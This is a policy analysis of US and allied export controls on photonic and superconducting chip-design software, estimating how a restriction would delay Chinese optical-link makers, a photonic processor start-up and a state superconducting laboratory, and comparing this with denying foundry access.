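Ansys' *Export Compliance* classifies every Ansys product as EAR99 except those it names, and it does not name Lumerical. Ansys published the same classification before the May 2025 restriction. Cadence gives 3D991 as the code for design software used before a layout goes to the factory, and the entry for Virtuoso is inferred from that.

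Lumerical's classification is generous but defensible. 3D991 covers software specially designed for many less sensitive electronic devices, including chips that exchange at least 150 gigabytes of data a second with other chips, not counting ordinary memory. An optical link that carries 800 gigabits a second in each direction handles 200 gigabytes a second in total, so the chips inside it could qualify. But customers also use Lumerical to design sensors, solar panels and much slower links, so its makers can reasonably say that they did not design the software specially for listed chips.

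### Whether the May 2025 letters covered photonic tools

The letters covered some photonic layout and checking tools but not the leading simulator. Cadence's letter listed the codes 3D991 and, for related technology, 3E991, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Multiple Companies Disclose Receiving BIS Orders to Halt China Exports* (2025). When the restriction ended, Hemmelgarn announced that Siemens had restored access to products under the same two codes. The restriction therefore covered Siemens's L-Edit and Calibre, and almost certainly Cadence's Virtuoso too.

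The BIS letters restricting chip-design software did not cover Lumerical, for two reasons. First, Kirkland & Ellis note that the requirements bound only the companies that received letters, and Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Rescinds Is-Informed Letter Restrictions for Chip Design, Energy Companies* (2025) names only Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens as the chip-design companies involved. Lumerical then belonged to Ansys, which was still separate from Synopsys. Second, Lumerical's export classification code was not one the letters covered. Ansys' shares still fell along with those of Cadence and Synopsys, according to Schnitger Corp's *US government tells vendors to stop selling EDA in China* (2025).

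The status of Synopsys' own photonic tools is less certain. Synopsys (2025) disclosed its letter without mentioning codes or products. If the letter used the same codes as the others, it probably covered OptoCompiler, a chip-layout tool, and may or may not have covered RSoft. The difference may not have mattered to new customers in China, because Synopsys stopped taking new orders there, according to a Reuters report cited by Schnitger Corp.

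Synopsys now owns Lumerical, but a repeat of the 2025 restriction would still not cover it if BIS used the same codes and accepted Ansys' classification of the software as EAR99. To cover Lumerical, BIS would have to name the product or include EAR99 software.

### Published code and private help

The EAR do not apply to most published software, meaning software that its owner has made available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Open-source licences allow people to pass software on, so anyone in China, including a company on the Entity List, can download Meep, GDSFactory or SAX without a US export licence. Some encryption software has to meet extra conditions, but these matter little for a program that simulates light.

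The exclusion has its strangest effect in superconducting logic. The ColdFlux team, led by an American university, made qPALACE to lay out SFQ circuits. SIMIT in Shanghai can download the code because it is public, but if the team had kept it private, they would probably have needed a licence under 3D001 to send SIMIT a copy.

Software does not qualify for the exclusion for published software just because it is free of charge. Flexcompute's free edition of PhotonForge is closed source, and the exclusion would not apply if its terms stop users from passing it on. Most PDKs are not published either, because foundries release them only under confidentiality agreements. GDSFactory+ is also not published, even though it builds on an open-source program.

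The exclusion also doesn't cover private help. Under the EAR, "technology" includes conversations, drawings, test results and manuals. If a Chinese university on the Entity List reports a fault in Meep and an engineer in California posts a correction in the public repository, the engineer needs no licence because the correction is published. If the engineer instead spends a week on private calls adapting Meep to the university's modulator process, those calls will probably transfer unpublished technology, which requires a licence. The same calls with an unlisted civilian company would usually not require one. Separate rules limit the help that Americans can give certain Chinese chip factories, even when those Americans export no American product.

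The government could try to narrow the exclusion, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code. A ban on publishing a photonic simulator would very likely be challenged in court, and it would not affect copies already in China.

### When American rules apply to foreign software

A foreign program can come under the EAR because of its American content. For China, the threshold is 25 percent of the program's value, counting only content that would itself need a licence for China. Suppose a German simulator costs €20,000 and includes American code worth €6,000, or 30 percent. The whole simulator needs a licence for China if that code does, but if the code is EAR99, none of its value counts toward the threshold for an ordinary Chinese customer.

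The foreign direct product rules use a different test and can apply to a foreign product made directly with certain American technology or software, or in a plant that depends on them, when it is going to particular customers, uses or countries. These rules are powerful for chips because foundries rely on American machines and design tools. But programmers mostly write simulators with ordinary compilers and code libraries, which the chip-related rules don't target, so the current rules probably miss most foreign photonic software.

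Four suppliers show how far American authority extends:

- **VPIphotonics, Germany.** Nothing public suggests that its circuit simulator contains enough controlled American code. The United States could control a copy sent from an American server or office, but the company could supply the same software from Germany.
- **Photon Design, Britain.** The position is much the same, and the United States would need British help.
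- **Luceda, Belgium.** Chinese ownership gives the United States no authority over Belgian code. BIS could add its owner, Semitronix, to the Entity List, which would make it harder for Semitronix to get Lumerical and other American products. Semitronix would still have IPKISS.
- **SUN Magnetics, South Africa.** American intelligence funding helped pay for InductEx's development but does not by itself make the program American. Sun Magnetics has offered an older version with a modified copy of FastHenry, an inductance solver from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. FastHenry is public, so it would not count as controlled content.

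The United States could write a broader rule for foreign design software. A company with many American customers might obey it, but enforcing it against an unwilling German or South African company would be much harder.

### What allied governments would have to do

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 countries that agree on common lists of sensitive goods and apply them through their own laws. Its members include Germany, Britain, Belgium and South Africa, but not China. The lists cover superconducting digital gates and software specially designed to develop them, so exporting InductEx to China might already require a South African licence. That would depend on whether the authorities thought SUN Magnetics had specially designed it for listed circuits, since people also use the program to design qubits and magnetic sensors.

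Ordinary photonic design software is not on the Wassenaar Arrangement's common control lists, and adding it would require the agreement of every member, including Russia. In 2024, the United States and its partners avoided the need for unanimity by coordinating their quantum and semiconductor controls outside Wassenaar. Britain added such controls to its own list in April 2024, and the EU did so in November 2025.

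Siemens' classifications show that American and European rules still differ. Calibre and Tanner have the code 3D991 in the United States but none in the EU. The version of Calibre for gate-all-around chips has the code 3D006 in both. A European supplier can therefore usually sell ordinary layout software to a civilian customer in China without a licence. Britain inherited its main list from the EU and seems to be in a similar position. Britain and the EU can both require licences for unlisted products in some cases, for example when the exporter knows the product is intended for military use in a country under an arms embargo.

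To restrict photonic circuit simulation, the United States would need at least Germany, Britain and Canada to adopt new controls. Restricting device simulation would also require controls in Sweden, home of COMSOL, and France, home of Dassault Systèmes. An EU member can introduce a national control on its own, but suppliers elsewhere could then take the business. Allied countries' control lists also exempt software in the public domain, so none of these controls would cover Meep.

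### Function, end use or customer

A rule based on what software does would have to separate photonic simulators from the other programs that solve Maxwell's equations, which engineers use to design phone antennas, medical scanners and telecoms equipment. The distinction is awkward even in Ansys' own classifications, which put HFSS, a tool for antennas and electronics, under 3D991 and Lumerical under EAR99, although both solve the same equations. A rule covering every Maxwell solver would disrupt several large industries to control a small one. If the rule covered only solvers specially designed for photonic chips, suppliers could cite their other customers as evidence that their software was not specially designed for that purpose.

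Officials could list features instead, as they did for 3D006 and 3D992. A rule might cover any simulator that can load a photonic PDK and produce a layout. But suppliers can sell features separately. Siemens' circuit-board program PADS, for example, is classified as EAR99 without chip simulation and as 3D991 with it. A supplier could remove PDK support from the version it sells in China, and customers could restore much of that support with scripts.

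End-use controls avoid the problem of defining the software. An exporter already needs a licence for any chip-design software subject to the EAR, even EAR99 software, if it knows that the customer will use the software to design an advanced electronic chip for production in China. Most photonic chips do not count as advanced, because they have much larger features and few or no transistors. So BIS would have to write a new rule to cover, say, optical links in AI data centres. But the same component can serve an AI data centre, a telephone network or a video service, and its designer may not know where it will be used.

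A related rule could already affect photonic designers. Exporters need a licence for software classified under an electronics export code if it is for making chips at a Chinese factory and they do not know whether that factory also makes advanced chips. The rule could cover a copy of L-Edit for a photonic chip, but not Lumerical, which is classified as EAR99 rather than under an electronics code.

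Controls on named customers are the easiest to write, and they cover Lumerical without a new classification code. In the Cadence case, the Bureau of Industry and Security counted even EAR99 items among the unlawful exports. But customers can evade these controls, as Cadence's did by buying under another name for five years.

| Basis of the control | Installed software | Cloud software |
|---|---|---|
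| Function | Stops new copies, updates and keys, while old copies run until their keys expire | May not apply if the customer only uploads designs and receives results |
| End use | The supplier depends mostly on what the customer tells it | The supplier can see the designs, but may not need a licence to run them |
| Named customer | Stops new copies, updates and keys, even for EAR99 software | The supplier can close the account, but the customer can open another under a different name |

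Licence keys give officials some control over installed software. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) clarified the export rules for these keys in December 2024, and a key now has the same classification as the program it unlocks, even if the customer installed the program years ago. Officials could not use these rules to end a permanent licence, because the customer would never need a new key.

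Existing law is harder to apply to cloud software, even though cloud software is easier to switch off. ESD Alliance explains that providing software as a service does not inherently involve an export, although downloading software or creating technology with the service may. BIS might therefore be unable to make Flexcompute stop serving Chinese users just by giving Tidy3D a stricter code. BIS's rule on remote access concerns exported AI chips, so it would not apply if Flexcompute's servers were in the United States. The government might need financial sanctions or a new law. In June 2026, members of both parties in Congress were working on remote access legislation.

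For photonic software, the most practical measure under current law would be for BIS to name customers and write to Synopsys about Lumerical and to Keysight about RSoft. BIS could do that without defining a photonic simulator or waiting for a new Wassenaar entry. The named customers could still download Meep, or buy a simulator from VPIphotonics if Germany did not also restrict sales to them.

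## What a restriction would do in three AI hardware cases

Suppose the United States orders every American supplier of photonic and superconducting design software to stop serving one named Chinese organisation. Cloud services end that day. Installed programs keep running until their licence keys expire, but the organisation gets no new keys, updates or support. No allied government joins in. The organisation keeps its American tools for ordinary electronic chips, although in practice officials would struggle to allow Cadence's layout software for one kind of chip and forbid it for another.

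If the organisation rents its software for two or three years at a time and its renewals fall evenly over that period, its licence keys have 12 to 18 months left on average. Nobody has measured how a licence cut-off would affect photonic or superconducting design, so any figure for the delay is an estimate. As a rough guide, a fast photonic foundry returns test chips in about two months, so each extra round of testing adds about that long.

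### A maker of optical links for AI data centres

Copper cables carry most of the data within a rack of AI processors, and optical fibre carries it between racks. Quinn's *China, the FCC, and the Logic of Transceivers* says an optical module draws roughly a hundred times as much power as a one-metre copper cable, so operators use optical links only where copper is inadequate.

Most optical links use pluggable transceivers, modules at the edge of a network switch that turn electrical signals into light and back. The electrical signal weakens on its way across the switch's circuit board, and the processor that restores it uses about half of the module's power. Near-packaged optics shorten the electrical path to a few centimetres by putting the optical chip on the same board as the switch chip. Co-packaged optics put both chips in one package. Either arrangement makes repairs much more expensive.

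Co-packaged optics have only just reached the market. In August 2026 Nvidia announced volume production of its Spectrum-X photonic switch, which is made with TSMC's photonic manufacturing process and assembled by Foxconn (UDN's *AI運算再快也怕「塞車」 解析破局關鍵CPO共同封裝光學*). TrendForce had reported in July that Nvidia was shipping to selected partners and Broadcom was shipping in limited numbers, and that manufacturing yields, photonic factory capacity and advanced packaging could limit growth (Telecompaper's *Nvidia and Broadcom ramp up CPO switch production*).

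The American company Lightmatter expects to ship near-packaged products in 2027 and to reach very large volumes of co-packaged ones in 2029. Its chief executive, Nick Harris, says the two main shortages are lasers and fibre, according to UDN's *Lightmatter攜台廠OCP秀200Tbps交換器 CPO拚2029年大出貨*. Neither Harris's list nor TrendForce's includes design software.

Chinese companies dominate the market for finished transceivers, and InnoLight is the world's largest supplier. By the time of a trade fair in Shenzhen in September 2026, Chinese makers were mass-producing 1.6-terabit-per-second modules, but most of their near-packaged and co-packaged products were still prototypes (UDN's *深圳光博會驚艷…1.6T躍主角 產業鏈新一輪產品迭代來了*). InnoLight's first near-packaged chip entered initial production in November at a California factory owned by the Israeli foundry Tower.

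Crealights, a smaller Beijing company, simulates the light, heat and electronics in each component, compares the results with measurements of finished wafers, and corrects its models, according to its prospectus, *Global Offering* (Crealights, 2026). Outside foundries then make the chips. The company says it has also developed its own process design kit (PDK).

If a company of this kind relied on Lumerical and lost it, its existing products would keep shipping, because the foundry already has the layouts and doesn't need a simulator to make another wafer. On the first day, the engineers would lose any cloud simulations and the supplier's help, but they would keep everything installed on their own machines.

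After its license keys expired, the company could still use every component already in its library, but it would have lost its usual tools for designing new ones, such as a faster modulator or a coupler that feeds light into a near-packaged chip. It would probably have found other tools by then. Open-source solvers can handle couplers, Luceda's software can draw the layout, and a German company sells a circuit simulator. A new modulator would take more work because open-source programs are weakest at modulator design.

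The estimated delay is at most two months for a product that reuses existing components and three to nine months for one that needs a new modulator. The longer estimate covers one to three months to test another solver and rebuild the models, followed by one to three extra rounds of test chips. A company that began looking for replacements on the first day could do much of this before its keys expired and might lose almost no time. Its later designs might still need more test chips, since its engineers would trust their simulations less.

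Even with a nine-month delay, Chinese data centres would have plenty of optical links because they could keep buying pluggable modules, but those modules would use more electricity than newer designs. Huawei has shown a near-packaged module that carries 7.2 terabits a second and uses about 60 percent less power than conventional designs, according to ServerNews' *Huawei разработала модуль NPO с пропускной способностью до 7,2 Тбит/с*. On those figures, conventional links would use about two and a half times as much power.

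Huawei is also the closest case to a real test of the restriction. It has been on the US Entity List since 2019, so American suppliers need an export licence to sell it even Lumerical. In 2025 it nevertheless had 98.4 percent of the Chinese market for optical links that join AI processors into one large system, according to Frost & Sullivan figures reported by Caixin Global (2026). Huawei may have used old software licences or other companies' software, and it probably owes much of that share to selling the links inside its own AI systems, but seven years on the list did not keep it out of this technology.

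Relevance is the easiest of the five conditions to meet here, because AI data centres use almost everything that Crealights makes. The software is necessary only for new components. American suppliers dominate device simulation, but are much less dominant in layout and circuit simulation. Officials could name InnoLight or Crealights in an order, but an unlisted affiliate could then buy the software. The case most clearly fails the condition that there be no substitutes, because a competent engineering team could assemble adequate tools before its licences expire.

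### A start-up designing a photonic processor

Lightelligence, a Shanghai company founded by the MIT-trained scientist Shen Yichen in 2017, sells optical links and accelerator cards that compute with light. It raised about $323 million when it listed in Hong Kong in April 2026, according to EFE's *Productor chino de chips fotónicos Lightelligence multiplica valor por 5*. Sales grew from 60 million yuan in 2024 to 106 million in 2025, according to MForum.ru (2026), but the company lost about 1.3 billion yuan that year.

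Its second-generation processor, PACE 2, multiplies numbers in a 128-by-128 optical matrix. According to MForum.ru, the PACE line is 100 times faster than an Nvidia RTX 3080, a gaming card from 2020, and 25 times faster than a specialised machine from Toshiba. Both comparisons used the Ising model, a mathematical description of interacting magnets, rather than an AI workload.

Each pass through the optical processor's matrix involves 16,384 multiplications. At an assumed rate of a billion passes a second, the chip would perform about 16 trillion multiplications a second. Nvidia's H100, an AI processor from 2022, can perform about 1,000 trillion at 8-bit precision, roughly 60 times as many. The optical chip might respond faster or use less energy per operation, but a data centre would need a very large number of them to replace its H100s.

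In 2025, photonic chips had 0.5 percent of the Chinese market for chips that run trained AI models. Frost & Sullivan forecasts that their share will reach 20 percent by 2040.

A company like Lightelligence would need simulation more than a maker of optical links does, because its designs are less settled and small errors add up as light crosses a large matrix. It must also simulate the optical chip together with the electronic chip that feeds it data and reads the results. On the first day of a cut-off, it could keep using its installed tools, and even after those expired it could draw the regular matrix with scripts.

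The difficulty would come at renewal, when the company had to move its combined simulations to an electrical simulator and check them again. This would delay its next processor by an estimated 4 to 12 months, assuming two to four months for that work and one to four extra rounds of test chips. After a year, the company would probably have a working set of tools but weaker models of its modulators and detectors. Losing a year would hurt a start-up with such heavy losses much more than it would hurt Huawei.

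Lightelligence has money to spend on the problem. It plans to put about 70 percent of the proceeds from its listing into research over five years, or more than $40 million a year. The global market for photonic layout software is perhaps a third of that.

The software conditions look somewhat better for this case than for optical links, because the software is more necessary and its substitutes are slightly worse. But relevance is low, because delaying a product with such a small market share would hardly affect Chinese AI in the next few years. Even if Frost & Sullivan's forecast came true, the lasting effect would be modest. A share that grew steadily from 0.5 to 20 percent over 15 years would rise by about 28 percent a year, so a one-year delay would leave the industry with about 16 percent in 2040 instead of 20.

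An order that also covered mainstream design software would do far more damage, because the start-up could not easily design its electronic chip without that software. But most of the leverage would then come from controlling mainstream tools.

### A state laboratory designing superconducting logic

Superconducting logic is still a long way from AI data centres, although researchers made progress in 2026. Electronics For You's *Superconducting Circuits Reach Record Density* reports that the Belgian research centre imec made a circuit with 3.8 million Josephson junctions per square centimetre. D-Wave's quantum processor has about 1.5 million. Imec has also made superconducting wires 30 nanometres wide, using methods that suit the 300-millimetre wafers of ordinary chip factories. It estimates that superconducting chips could eventually be up to 100 times as energy-efficient as conventional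 ones (ETN's *Suprajohtava piiri voi ratkaista CMOSin teho-ongelman*).

In the best recent test on an AI task, Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States and its partners, including the start-up Great Sky, ran a superconducting neural-network chip on data from a fusion experiment. The chip sorted unusual events and forecast disruptions in the plasma while processing a million samples a second, according to ExecutiveGov's *Brookhaven-Led Team Tests Superconducting AI Chip* (2026). The team plans to show a network ten times larger in early 2027. This speed is useful for controlling a plasma, but the task is tiny compared with running a language model.

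Snowcap Compute, a Californian start-up, has the most direct commercial plan. It raised $23 million in 2025 and promised 25 times the performance per watt of current chips, with a first chip by the end of 2026, according to TechIntelPro. Its chief executive used to run an emerging-technologies group at Cadence (SiliconANGLE's *Superconducting chip startup Snowcap Compute reels in $23M* (2025)). Snowcap has said that it solved the design-software problems that held the field back (Verdict), but a working chip would be much better evidence. SEEQC has instead used superconducting logic to control a five-qubit quantum processor.

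The natural target for a restriction would be the Shanghai Institute of Microsystem and Information Technology (SIMIT), whose working neural network has 1,050 junctions. SIMIT would lose very little on the first day of a cut-off, because it has its own factory and can use open-source simulators. An American order might not cover InductEx, the South African program for calculating inductance.

If South Africa joined the restriction, SIMIT's engineers would eventually need another way to calculate inductance. They could adapt a public solver and calibrate it against test loops made in their own factory. The estimated delay for chips of up to a few thousand junctions is zero to three months, because the laboratory could reuse cells it has already measured.

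For an irregular processor with 100,000 junctions, however, adapting open-source layout software might take 6 to 12 months, and building and calibrating an inductance tool might take 3 to 6. The delay would be 6 to 12 months if different people did the two jobs at once, but could reach 18 if the same people did both. The resulting software might also waste space on the chip for years. But SIMIT would first have to manufacture such a chip reliably. If that took two more years, its programmers could finish the software in the meantime, and the restriction would cause no delay.

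SIMIT therefore falls short on nearly every condition, including relevance, because superconducting logic does no significant AI computing yet. If that changed, imec's manufacturing lead would probably matter more than software. The wires in most layers of SIMIT's published process are more than 30 times as wide as imec's narrowest.

### Denying the foundry instead

The InnoLight case shows how much more a foundry controls. InnoLight has worked with Tower for years, and by 2023 it was mass-producing parts for 400-gigabit modules on one of Tower's processes, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Tower Semiconductor and InnoLight partner*. It now has chips in production at two Tower sites in the United States, one in Israel and one in Japan (dientuungdung.vn's *Thiết bị quang NPO đầu tiên của InnoLight bước vào sản xuất*).

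If Tower stopped making those chips, InnoLight would run out of products once it had used up its stock and the wafers already in progress, and no simulator could prevent that. InnoLight would have to find another foundry and redesign its chips for a process whose waveguides and modulators behave differently, so the measurements in Tower's PDK would be almost useless.

Moving an optical-link chip to a new foundry would take an estimated 11 to 24 months. This assumes one to three months to get the foundry's PDK, three to six to redesign the components, four to nine for two or three rounds of test chips, and three to six for customers to approve the new product. A start-up's processor would need more redesign and perhaps a fourth test round but less customer testing, for a total of 8 to 24 months.

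| Next design | Estimated delay without American software | Estimated delay after losing a foreign foundry |
|---|---|---|
| Optical link with a new modulator | 3–9 months | 11–24 months |
| Photonic processor | 4–12 months | 8–24 months |
| Small superconducting chip at SIMIT | 0–3 months | None, because SIMIT has its own factory |

A foundry can also refuse to supply a new PDK while continuing to make a customer's older chips. This is a weaker measure because the customer can keep designing for the same process with its existing PDK, though it cannot move to the foundry's next process.

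A late PDK can delay even the most powerful customers. In July 2026 TechNews' *輝達暫棄台積電 COUPE 方案* (2026) reported a market rumour that Nvidia was turning from TSMC's photonic platform to Tower's, partly because TSMC was slow to develop a PDK for silicon nitride, a common waveguide material. A month later Nvidia announced its network switch built on TSMC's platform, so the rumour was either wrong or about another product. It was believable because design software cannot make up for a late PDK.

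Foundries and software suppliers also link their products. Tower Semiconductor (2026) has announced that the PDK for one of its laser-integrated processes, developed with OpenLight, is being added to those Cadence's software supports. A Chinese customer that lost access to Cadence's tools would lose this convenient way to design for the process, even if Tower still wanted its business.

Denying foundry access also has limits. The US government could give orders directly to the two American sites, but InnoLight might ask Tower to move the work to Israel or Japan. A company that already used a Chinese foundry would lose nothing. The measure's advantage therefore depends on how good Chinese photonic foundries are, and making photonic chips does not require the advanced machines that China finds hardest to obtain.

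### Conditions and monitoring

A government could allow access to the software on the condition that customers declare what they are designing and for whom. Suppliers might issue license keys that last three months instead of three years, and renew them only if the customer makes this declaration. The shorter term would let the supplier act quickly if it learned that a declaration was false.

The supplier would rarely learn this from the software, because an installed program runs on the customer's own computers. The supplier knows who signed the contract, which programs the customer rents and has downloaded, and how many people can use them. It sees a design only when an engineer sends one in with a request for help. Some customers might agree to share usage logs, but the supplier could not identify a chip from a log of running times.

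Cloud simulation reveals much more, because Flexcompute's servers need a component's shape, its materials and the wavelength of the light to simulate it. From these, an expert could tell a modulator from a lens and might recognise an unusual design. But one simulated component doesn't indicate where the customer will use it, or whether they will make a hundred chips or a million.

AI agents could change this, because engineers tell an agent in plain words what they want. A request for a link of a certain bandwidth between AI processors would reveal the design's purpose as well as its shape. Monitoring designers would therefore work much better through an agent hosted by an American company than through a simulator, but Chinese companies would have a strong reason to avoid such an agent.

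A foundry can see more than any software supplier because it receives the complete layout and knows how many wafers the customer orders. A 300-millimetre wafer holds roughly 1,300 photonic chips of 50 square millimetres, so a foundry that has processed a thousand wafers knows it has made over a million chips for its customer, including faulty ones. A government estimating the growth of AI clusters would learn much more from that chip count than from a list of simulations.

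Customers would have good reasons to object to monitoring. An unfinished design is among a chip company's most valuable secrets, and InnoLight competes with American companies such as Coherent. Layouts may contain a foundry's confidential components, which the customer has promised not to share. China's Data Security Law also forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law-enforcement agencies without official approval. Customers in Europe or Japan would also wonder whether the supplier was inspecting their work.

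A supplier could report only totals, such as the number of licences or the amount of simulation each customer buys. This would protect the designs, but heavy simulation may only reflect a company's inefficiency. Declarations of end use would be more informative if they were true, but after the Cadence case officials could hardly rely on them.

Conditions also work only while the customer would rather accept them than change tools. A Chinese start-up might accept an annual declaration, but it would have a strong reason to switch to Meep if it had to give the supplier copies of its layouts.

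### The costs, and the argument over timing

Suppliers would lose little revenue by cutting off Crealights. The company spent 104 million yuan, about $15 million, on research in 2025. Assuming 5 percent of that went on photonic design software, suppliers would lose less than $1 million a year. Chinese retaliation against Synopsys' mainstream business could cost far more.

China could also retaliate through the optical supply chain. The lasers in these links use indium phosphide, and the wafers come mainly from China, the United States and Japan. Quinn writes that Western companies are strong in the middle of the transceiver supply chain, while China firmly controls the basic materials at the bottom. Lasers are already in short supply, so a Chinese restriction on these materials would quickly hurt American AI companies.

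Those companies also depend on Chinese modules. In August 2026 Reuters reported that the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was drafting a ban on new models of Chinese transceivers. A trade association for large data-centre operators and optics companies then urged the FCC not to restrict transceivers, because supply problems could delay construction. Restricting InnoLight's access to design software would be milder than banning its products, but if it worked, some of the delay would fall on American data centres.

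The damage to research is harder to quantify. Chinese and Western scientists publish in the same journals and use the same open-source programs, so both would lose if Chinese groups stopped sharing results. Governments would also lose information, because most of what outsiders know about SIMIT's chips comes from papers its own researchers chose to publish.

Supporters of an early restriction can point to unusually fast change in optical hardware for AI. TrendForce expects the market for near-packaged and co-packaged optics to grow from about $100 million in 2025 to more than $39 billion in 2030, according to UDN's *AIDC升級潮 供應鏈進補*. *Nvidia CPO roadmap positions TSMC COUPE for next AI infrastructure wave* (Chen, 2026) reports that Nvidia's roadmap raises the bandwidth of an AI rack from about 130 terabytes a second to more than 1,000. Companies are designing the components for these products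 now, and a restriction would do the most harm before a component is finished.

A short delay could also lose a company many sales in such a market. TrendForce's forecast implies that sales more than triple every year, so if a company arrived nine months late, the market would already be almost two and a half times as large and its competitors would be established. Chinese solvers have little public record of success, but by 2029 they may have been used to design several generations of chips, and a restriction would then achieve much less.

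The opposing argument is that InnoLight might lose foreign customers because of a delay, but the delay would matter less inside China, where Huawei has nearly the whole market for links within AI systems and could wait for its own engineers. American companies would gain sales abroad, while Chinese AI developers would lose some energy efficiency for a few months.

A restriction would also encourage Chinese companies to switch to domestic software, as a restriction on mainstream tools would. Engineers at InnoLight or Lightelligence would have to make a Chinese simulator work, and their measurements would improve it for its other users in China.

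The best time for an early restriction may already have passed. Ayar Labs and MediaTek (2026) announced on 3 December that they had sent a family of optical chips to TSMC for manufacture, and they are still waiting for the first ones to test. A month earlier, InnoLight had its first near-packaged chip in production and had finished several more designs for Tower's larger wafers. The engineers can reuse components from these chips in the next generation even if they lose their licence for the design software.
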